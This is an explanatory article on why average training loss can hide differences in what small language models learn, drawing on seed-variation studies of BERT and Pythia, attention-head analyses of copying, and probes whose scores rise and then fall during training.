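# Training loss and targeted probes as measures of what a small language model has learned

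## What a loss figure measures and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands of them. Developers train the model on a large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. The training loss is the average error in these predictions on the training text. It is the one number that training lowers directly, recording it takes almost no extra computation, and researchers routinely use it to judge which of two models has learned more.

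That use is most doubtful for small language models, those with between a few million and two billion weights (also called parameters). A network of that size cannot store everything that would help it predict its training text. Some error always remains, and an average does not show where it is. Researchers therefore also build probes, each of which tests a single skill, such as repeating a passage word for word.

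### From prediction to loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work with the context "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the text goes on with "all", the error at this position is the negative logarithm of 0.44, which is 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the error is 2.53. A probability of 1 on the correct token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Averaging over a text of T tokens gives the loss:

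loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token at position t, given all the tokens before it)

At every position the model receives the true preceding text, not its own earlier predictions, so a wrong prediction does not affect later ones. The loss is in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both figures. *N-gram Language Models*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, compares three simple models that predict words from counts in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On a test set of 1.5 million words, a model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word as well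 reduced this to 170, and using the previous two words reduced it to 109. These perplexities correspond to losses of 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats.

### When two loss figures are comparable

Training loss comes from the text the model trains on. Held-out loss (also called validation or test loss) is the same average on text that the developers kept out of training. The distinction matters because a model can lower its training loss by memorising the training text and still predict new text badly. When a model passes through a huge corpus only once, the two losses stay close, because the developers record the loss on each batch of text before the weights adjust to it. Passages that occur many times in the corpus are an exception. The two losses diverge when a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, as often happens in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on narrower material).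 If test text leaks into the training set, the held-out loss will be lower than it would be on text the model had not seen.

Two loss figures are comparable if they come from the same text, split into tokens by the same tokenizer. The text matters because some text is more predictable than other text. The tokenizer matters because one may split a sentence into ten tokens and another into fourteen. The loss is the total error divided by the number of tokens, so the two averages have different denominators, and each prediction is also a choice from a different list of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity to compare models that share a tokenizer.

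The common remedy for differing tokenizers is bits per byte, which divides the total error, in bits, by the number of bytes in the text, a number that is the same for every tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, and a widely used evaluation program reports it as such. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) disputes this with a test on untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss on every token is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Untrained models should all score the same, but their bits per byte differ because a larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. Their bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary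 of 504 on Hindi, about 24,000 on English web text, and 117,000 on Russian.

The difficulty remains after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also trained a copy of one network with each of 85 tokenizers, using the same documents in the same order, and compared bits per byte with scores on benchmarks, which are standard public tests. The correlation was +0.02 on BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was −0.30, so lower loss went with higher scores, as expected, but accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Noise explains some of this weakness, since scores differed between tokenizers by only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they differ from run to run. It does not explain the BLiMP result well, because BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. Bits per byte is still a valid measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer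 together encode a text, but it cannot show how much of a difference in that figure is due to the model.

### The floor under the loss

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. The standard identity that separates this unavoidable part from the model's own error is:

expected loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's

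If p is the true probability of each possible next token and q is the model's, the expected loss is −Σ p ln q. Adding and subtracting Σ p ln p splits this into the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q). Entropy depends only on the text. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and no forecaster can achieve a lower average loss than that. KL divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. When two models are evaluated on the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, interpret this difference as the number of extra nats per token that the worse model would need to encode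 the text.

Nobody knows the entropy of real text, because nobody knows its true distribution. Any model's loss, if measured on enough text, is an upper bound on that entropy, and better models lower the bound. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effective entropy of its 10,000 test passages at about 0.71 bits per byte. Without such an estimate, a single loss figure is hard to interpret. A loss of 3.0 nats could be 2.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 nats of model error, or 2.0 nats of entropy and 1.0 nats of model error.

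The divergence is a sum over contexts, as Aboulalaâ (2026) sets out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Each context contributes the model's error in predicting what follows it, multiplied by how often the context occurs. No term is negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) states formally that the loss reaches its minimum if and only if the model's predictions match the true ones in almost every context, where "almost" exempts only contexts that have no probability of occurring. A model at the minimum would therefore have no hidden weakness on the kind of text used to measure the loss, and a probe made from such text would find nothing that the loss had missed.

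Real models do not reach the minimum loss. Aboulalaâ points out that the true distribution generally lies outside the set of distributions a given network can express, so even ideal training ends at the nearest one in that set. For a small network, that may be some distance from the true distribution. Two models with the same loss above the minimum may have their errors in different contexts, because the loss is a sum and can reach the same total in many ways. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with the same training loss differed in how well they did on later tasks, most of all when that loss was close to its best possible value.

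### Two worked examples

Suppose 98% of the tokens in a text are ordinary, and two models both have an average loss of 3.0 nats on them. Another 1% are copied tokens, which repeat a passage from earlier in the document. The last 1% are factual tokens, such as an author's name after the title of a book.

| Kind of token | Share of text | Loss of model A (nats) | Loss of model B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
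| Ordinary | 98% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Copied | 1% | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Factual | 1% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| All tokens | 100% | 3.01 | 3.01 |

In both models, ordinary tokens contribute 2.94 to the average loss, and copying and factual tokens together contribute 0.07, so both have a perplexity of about 20.3. Yet model A can copy but knows almost no facts, while model B knows the facts but can barely copy. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.61 on the correct token, and a loss of 6.5 to about 0.0015. A few dozen test questions on each ability would show this difference to anyone choosing between the models for a particular job.

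Average loss can barely change when a model learns a rarely used skill, even if its loss on all other tokens stays the same. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a simple sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5.0 to 0.1 during training. The probability of the right answer has risen from under 1% to about 90%, which most people would describe as learning to add. The average loss falls by only 4.9 divided by 1,000, or 0.0049 nats. If the average was 3.0 before, perplexity falls from 20.1 to 20.0. Raising the probability of every correct token by half a percent, for instance from 0.400 to 0.402, would lower the average loss by about the same amount without giving the model a new skill.

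A gap of 0.0049 nats is large enough to detect. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula for the number of tokens an ideal observer must read to decide, with a 5% risk of error, which of two models predicts better. For this gap it gives about 540 tokens, though the true figure is nearer 1,000 because the observer has to wait for a sum to appear. But that calculation assumes that the two models differ only on sums. Real models differ slightly on nearly every token, which makes it harder to attribute a gap in loss to one skill than to detect it. For example, a model that could add but was 0.005 nats worse on the other 999 tokens would show no advantage in its average loss.

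Frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, partly addresses this by also recording the average log-probability separately for each vocabulary entry, however rare. This helps when a skill is tied to particular tokens, but it helps less with copying, which can involve any token.

Loss is still a reasonable guide in general. *N-gram Language Models* observes that perplexity usually moves together with performance on tasks, but warns that an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other. Gundlach and colleagues conjecture that most capabilities rise steadily as loss falls. They base this on a smooth curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. However, they calculated the losses with a formula from each model's size and training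 data instead of measuring them, and the models span a wide range of sizes, over which better prediction and better scores are likely to occur together. They also allow for exceptions such as arithmetic, whose rules a model needs for predicting only a small set of tokens. The dispute is therefore mostly about small differences in loss. A model whose loss is a full nat lower on the same text is very probably better at most things, but a difference of a hundredth of a nat is very weak evidence of which model is better.

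### Two kinds of probe

A behavioural probe tests one skill using inputs with known right answers, and scores either the model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns. For example, a tester checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "Katherine can't help herself" than to "Katherine can't help himself". Trott notes in *How a model got its weights* that such a test still measures the probability of strings, as the loss does, but differs in which strings the researcher picks and what they compare. In the example of models A and B, a behavioural probe for copying amounts to reading one row of the table instead of the bottom line.

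An activation probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, average the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, draw a line from one average to the other, and check which end of the line new sentences fall toward.

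Given a loss figure and a probe score for each of two models, we can ask whether the models differ in a way that the loss does not show, and whether the difference that the probe shows is real.

Equal losses and different probe scores suggest that the loss misses a difference between two models, but this evidence is only as good as the probe. The simplest problem is chance. On 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a five-point gap between two models means little. The scoring rule can also produce a score by itself. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. The letters tied, and the rule gave ties to the first option, so the models scored 22.95%, the share of questions whose correct answer comes first.

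A model may also give a right answer for the wrong reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of prompts that differ in one or a few decisive words, using four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, larger than the small models defined above. In two tests of grammar and word meaning, the decisive words accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity between the correct and incorrect versions. Some of the remainder is harmless, since an odd word also makes the words after it harder to predict. But the share that the decisive words explained did not correlate with accuracy, so a high score alone did not show that a model had relied on the expected cue.

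*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses two problems with activation probes. A classifier may find information that the model never uses in its predictions, and a powerful classifier may learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence about the model. Li and Kim guard against the second problem by keeping their classifier very simple and fitting another one to the same sentences with the labels shuffled. They count a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled version by a statistically significant margin of at least 5%. Neither precaution shows that the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the predictions change too.

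## Models that differ only in their random seed

The most direct way to test whether models with the same loss can differ in skill is to train one network several times on the same text, changing only the seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Because the models share the same size, design and training text, any difference in their probe scores comes from randomness in training or noise in the probe.

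### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT is a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, pretrained to fill in missing words. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

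All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to test whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on five kinds of pair for which that answer is wrong. Random guessing would score 50%.

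| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" / "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
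| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Copies that were 1.2 points apart on the standard test were up to 72 points apart on a targeted one. They were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories, though. Nearly all of them failed on passives, and nearly all did well on pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Even the best scores in the table are only modestly above guessing.

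McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss surface has many low points that are equally good for the training task, and that chance decides which one a run ends in. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They sorted the 100 copies by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. Sorting the copies by their scores on the word-overlap pairs gave essentially the same groups. The copies that made some use of syntax and the copies that relied on shared words therefore lie in separate basins.

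McCoy and colleagues compared accuracies, not losses, and repeated only the fine-tuning for each copy. They conjectured that the copies might vary even more if BERT's original training were also repeated.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Repeating the original training many times is expensive, and few groups have done it. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did so for Pythia, a family of openly released models trained on the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens. It added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of ten seeds per size and fifty runs. The seed changes the starting weights, and it also changes the training sequences because the training program shuffles the documents before packing them together. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints.

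Van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, trained activation probes for seven properties such as part of speech, and tracked statistics of the weights. Final accuracy at each model size was generally consistent across seeds, and probe results followed similar courses during training. Models of every size scored at chance on four of the eight tests, so those tests could not reveal differences between seeds.

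Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers on the four tests where all models beat chance, flagging any run whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The only outliers among the fifty runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell, but reliably forecasting final accuracy required data from the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The researchers conclude that language modelling is "largely stable", with some exceptions. Their rule compares a run only with others of its size, so it would flag no runs at a size where all ten differed widely.

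One of their own measurements, Cohen's κ, complicates the verdict. It measures how often two models choose the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The κ between seed 0 and the other seeds reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, when many models were probably still giving the same wrong default answer, then fell to about 0.5 for the rest of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5%. They would therefore answer more than a third of the questions differently while scoring about the same. Some of this disagreement doesn't reflect different knowledge, since two models that are guessing will often guess differently. Still, equal accuracy is poor evidence that two runs know the same things.

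### When a run first solves a prompt

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same five sizes with ten seeds each and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They recorded the step at which each run first solved a single prompt, rather than averaging over a test. In their copying task, which they also call repetition, the prompt contains a string and then the same string again without its last token. A run passes if it gives the missing token the highest probability.

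Baherwani and colleagues first test the final checkpoint. If the run fails there, they count the skill as never having emerged. If it passes, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that passes, starting in the middle of training and moving earlier after a pass or later after a failure. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a run keeps solving the prompt once it has solved it. They say they verified this for their tasks, though other skills do disappear during training. They place the moment of emergence halfway between the first passing checkpoint and the one before it. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the estimate can be off by up to 500 steps, or about a billion tokens.

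All ten runs at 160 million parameters solved the copying prompt, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, only some runs had solved it by the last step. Successful runs of the same size solved it at different points throughout training, and larger models solved it earlier on average. Even small models learned early to complete a broken word that had appeared earlier in the prompt. A harder task requires giving the right name at the end of a sentence about two people, and most seeds at around 124 million parameters often failed it.

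A pass/fail threshold can make gradual progress look sudden, so Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability that each run assigned to the correct token. This probability stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. The threshold therefore didn't create the jump, but the checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish it from a gradual rise over two billion tokens of text.

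The greater weakness is the use of one prompt per skill. In an appendix, Baherwani and colleagues report that different prompts for the same task become solvable at different training steps, so some of the variation between seeds may come from the prompt rather than the skill. Their analysis of several copying prompts at 410 million parameters includes only the seven of ten runs that solved every prompt. The other three had solved the original prompt, so each presumably failed at least one of the new ones. If the two papers number the runs the same way, one of the seven, seed 4, is among the outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found. A run with poor benchmark scores could therefore copy more reliably than some runs with normal scores.

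### Why some small models never learn to copy

Baherwani and colleagues trace the sudden jumps to attention. Pythia models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head distributes weight over that token and the ones before it, and passes on information from them in proportion to this distribution, called its attention pattern. Copying needs patterns that put nearly all the weight on one or two tokens. It also needs two heads, each of little use without the other. One records which token came just before each token, and the other finds where the current token last appeared and retrieves what followed.

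To test whether these patterns are what a run lacks, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint that failed a prompt with the first that passed. They inserted the later model's attention pattern into the earlier model, one head at a time, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose. They discarded heads that had merely shifted weight to the first token of the prompt, a common by-product of training, and kept the 16 heads with the largest effects. Inserting all 16 patterns at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could evidently do the rest of the computation already but was attending to the wrong tokens. An activation probe alone does not provide this kind of causal test. However, the experiment covers only the last failing checkpoint, which may be a thousand steps or less from success,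 and does not show what a run that never succeeds is missing.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, a small network reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit shows whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the network has to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell in steps, one for each output bit learned, and networks trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers added a bias that pushed attention towards the right input bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 bits and without the bias, it could learn only the simplest patterns within 10,000 steps.

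Adding attention heads lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a network with more heads is more likely to learn one. If so, a small Pythia model that does not learn to copy within 143,000 steps had fewer chances and was unlucky. This explanation fits the data, but the Pythia runs do not isolate the effect of the number of heads, because models of different sizes also differ in other ways. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their artificial tasks require attention to fixed positions, whereas copying depends on what the text contains and may behave differently.

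### How close the losses are

If the runs that learned to copy also had clearly lower losses, training loss would be enough to tell them apart from the runs that did not. Baherwani and colleagues do not report the loss of each seed. Van der Wal and colleagues show training-loss curves only for the two outliers and refer readers to online logs for the others. So neither paper establishes that a run that learned to copy has the same loss as one that did not.

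Other experiments suggest how large the gap is likely to be. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained five times on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order did. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, two runs would typically differ by about 0.009 nats. Learning to do the sums in the earlier example, where one token in 1,000 was an answer, lowered the loss by 0.0049 nats. A run could therefore learn such a skill and still finish with a higher loss than a run that hadn't. This comparison is rough, because Pythia models train on about 1,500 times as much text, which may shrink the spread. Such variation still complicates comparisons of training settings. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM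 Models* (2026), Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and fitted a smooth surface to their losses before choosing the best settings, because random initialisation and data order, among other things, made single measurements unreliable.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to random weights. They then continued training it on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% MMLU questions, and did this 80 times with different random weights. The runs split into two groups. One group scored near 0% on MMLU because its runs did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The loss on MMLU questions was also split (p < 0.001), so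 scoring answers as right or wrong did not create the two groups. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak.

The single hump in training loss shows that no visible gap separated the runs that had learned the format from those that had not. The two groups could still have had different average losses, because two equally large groups with bell-shaped losses merge into one hump whenever their averages are within two standard deviations of each other. The skill was modest, since much of the split concerns the format of an answer and not knowledge of the subject. The runs also shared most of their original weights.

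In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The question examples in the training data fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The copies of BERT had also been trained on examples that a shortcut could largely satisfy. When two rules fit the training examples equally well, the training loss on those examples doesn't favor either, and the seed can determine which one a network learns.

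### Stable averages and unstable skills

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five of the ten Pythia seeds at each model size, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions on the same 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. Between about steps 16 and 256, the seeds became more alike as they all learned to predict tokens by overall frequency. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they grew sharply apart as they began to use context. Seeds of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell steadily throughout. Predictions of frequent words and of function words such as "the" became more similar across seeds, but on rare tokens the seeds ended further apart than they had been before training.

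The predictions of models trained from different seeds can move further apart even as every model improves, because models with the same loss can make different errors, even in a single context. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely to come next. One run gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and another does the reverse. Each has an expected loss of −½ ln 0.8 − ½ ln 0.2 = 0.92 nats, which is 0.22 above the entropy of 0.69. The KL divergence between the two runs is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83 nats, almost four times the divergence from the true distribution to either run.

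The findings of the two Pythia studies can both hold for the same fifty runs. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged accuracy over whole tests, where a run's chance gains on some items largely offset its chance losses on others. Baherwani and colleagues looked at one item at a time, so these gains and losses did not cancel out. The moderate κ is what we would expect if both findings hold.

Some individual skills are more predictable than others, though. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. The point in training at which they formed varied little across three seeds in each of six training set-ups. Van der Wal and colleagues also note that several such internal mechanisms appear in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion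 tokens, whatever the model size. Luck may matter less for very common patterns, which every run has many opportunities to learn, than for rarer or more intricate ones.

Chance can also shift benchmark averages enough to mislead. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that chance alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which is as large as many published improvements. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that first trains the model on artificial sequences, using three seeds for each. The ordinary models' average over several tasks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, spanned 1.6 points. Depending on the seed, the new method's apparent effect on BLiMP ranged from a loss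 of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. On a probe of verbatim retrieval, the method helped with two seeds and hurt with the third.

The risk is greater for a skill that a model either learns or doesn't. If a design learns to copy in half of its runs, two researchers who each train it once will get different results half the time. They could easily mistake the difference for an effect of something else they changed.

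## Skills that appear and vanish while training continues

The comparisons so far have mostly been between finished runs, or between the moments at which runs first solved a prompt. Both are simplest if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this was true of the tasks they tested in Pythia, but some small models lose skills they have learned.

### Three probes that rise and collapse

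In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets* (2026), Li and Sreedhar trained a transformer of 11.5 million parameters on a corpus resembling TinyStories, a collection of short stories in a young child's vocabulary. They ran two families of behavioural probes throughout training, with five seeds. Lexical or associative probes test whether the model has learned which words go together, such as "bread" and "butter". Structural probes test the form of a sentence, such as where it can end.

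On most of the lexical probes, the skill emerged at a reproducible time across seeds, and the model seemed to have learned the associations permanently. But scores on three of the eight structural probes peaked between step 180 and step 2,130 and then fell in every seed.

| Probe | Score at peak | Score at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Modal continuation (what follows a word like "could") | 87% | 66% |
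| Adjective order ("big red", not "red big") | 89% | 64% |

These falls are large and recur in all five seeds, so bad luck in one run is an unlikely explanation. The meaning of the final scores depends on the scoring rule. If the model was choosing between two options, 24% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the finished model usually picks the wrong option. If it had to rank the right token above the rest of its vocabulary, 24% is still far above chance, and the model has only become less reliable.

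### Locating the collapse

Li and Sreedhar trained two further seeds to find out where in the network the end-of-sentence skill had been lost. They kept the peak and final checkpoints of each run and compared them by activation patching. Like the transplants of attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints, this method overwrites one part of a model's computation with values recorded from another forward pass. The replacements presumably came from the peak checkpoint, so a rise in the final model's score would mark a place where something had been lost.

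The effect was concentrated in the first three blocks (layers) of the network. Patching them raised the score by 38.3 percentage points in one seed and 23.3 in the other. The first gain is 2.85 standard errors from zero, but the second is 1.83, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the evidence for this location comes mainly from one run.

Li and Sreedhar then removed attention heads one at a time (ablation) and found one critical head in each seed. It was head 0 of the first block in one seed and head 1 of the same block in the other. They report this as a failure to replicate, but it is a mild one, because the critical head was in the first block both times and the numbering of heads within a block is arbitrary, since they are interchangeable before training.

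Finally, Li and Sreedhar checked whether these heads had simply decayed. They used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a head's output raises or lowers the model's score for each candidate token. Some heads' effects had reversed since the peak, and one head's effect had weakened. Removing a reversed head from the final model helped on some probes and hurt on others, while removing the weakened head helped on none. A reversed head was therefore still useful, but in a different way than at the peak, and Li and Sreedhar describe it as repurposed. They offer all this as a hypothesis from one small model and say they have located the collapse without fully explaining it.

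### Forgetting or better prediction

A model's score on a probe can fall without the model getting worse. Full stops are among the most frequent tokens in simple stories, so a model that has learned little else will often predict them. Suppose a probe uses the prompt "The girl was happy" and counts the model as correct if its most probable next token is a full stop. An early model might give the full stop a probability of 0.30 and nothing else more than 0.10, and pass. A later model, having learned that "to" often follows "happy" in stories, might give "to" 0.45 and the full stop 0.35. It would fail the probe, even though it gives the full stop a higher probability than the early model did.

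Whether this happened depends on how the probes were built. Li and Sreedhar name the probes in their abstract but do not define them there, and they give no loss for the same steps. Judging by the names alone, the explanation fits the end-of-sentence probe well. It could also fit the modal probe if, for instance, the probe counted a verb after "could" as correct and the later model had learned to expect "not". Adjective order is harder to explain this way. The usual order is also the correct one, so a model that merely relied on common sequences would keep its score, and attending more to context is unlikely to make it start preferring "red big".

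Patching activations from the peak would restore the peak's behaviour whether that behaviour was a skill or a crude habit, so patching cannot distinguish the two. The ablation result is also compatible with either. It would be more informative to measure the loss on real story text separately at the places where a sentence ends and at the places where it could have ended but continued. The combined loss would fall for a model that had learned to tell these places apart, but not for one that had forgotten how sentences end.

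There is good independent evidence that small models pass through a stage of relying on crude heuristics. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile and divided its training into five stages.

| Steps | Change in held-out loss (nats) | What the model learned |
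|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | Which token usually follows the current one (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | Common sequences of three and four tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit for copying |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | Nothing that they could identify |

The model's predictions were closest to plain bigram frequencies at about step 900, when they were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match. They then moved away while the loss fell by another 2.14 nats. Scores on a probe that rewarded the most common next word given only the last word would have peaked near step 900 and then declined as the model improved. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites similar earlier findings that models rely on longer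 and longer word sequences as training continues. Step counts are not comparable across training set-ups, so the resemblance to Li and Sreedhar's peaks is only suggestive.

### Stages that the loss does not mark

Hoogland and colleagues did not find their stages by looking for bends in the loss. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. In a neural network many changes to the weights make almost no difference to the loss, and the more such changes there are, the lower the coefficient. The estimate comes from sampling weights close to the current ones, with a preference for those of low loss:

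coefficient ≈ nβ × (average loss of the nearby weights − loss of the current weights)

Here n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Stage boundaries are the points where the coefficient briefly stops changing. After finding these boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour and in the attention heads at the same times, and found some in four of the five stages.

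In the table, the change in loss at each stage is a poor guide to the change in the model's abilities. Loss fell by 0.40 nats in the stage that completed the copying circuit and by 0.34 in the final stage, where the researchers identified no new ability. Their measures were designed for structures they already knew about, so the model may have gained skills in the final stage that they did not think to test. The same division into stages recurred in runs with other seeds.

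The same paper also describes a skill that faded. A much smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The test loss fell by 0.12 over those steps. Large inputs were rare in the training data, so they barely affected the average loss.

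### A fall with the loss on record

Li and Sreedhar's case lacks the loss over the same steps, but that loss is available for a different skill. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked Pythia models on the naming task from the comparison of seeds. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. They counted how often the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one.

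In the 160-million-parameter model, this accuracy began near chance (50%), dropped to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later climbed to almost 100%. The loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell at every checkpoint through the dip, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dipped below chance in all nine further runs, which changed the seed, the data order or the starting weights, and fell to 27.7% on average. The dip persisted with new names and new sentence patterns.

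At the low point, the model gave John an average probability of 2.4% and Mary 1.2%, and most of its probability went to words other than the names in the prompt. Swapping the two probabilities would lower the loss at that position by about 0.7 nats. As with the rare sums in the earlier example, this affects too few tokens to be noticeable in the average loss, which fell by more than one nat over the period.

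Those small probabilities also limit what we can conclude from the dip. The model had no naming skill to lose at step 1,000, and a small difference can greatly shift the choice between two unlikely tokens. The dip does show that a model can become reliably worse than chance at a task while its general prediction improves.

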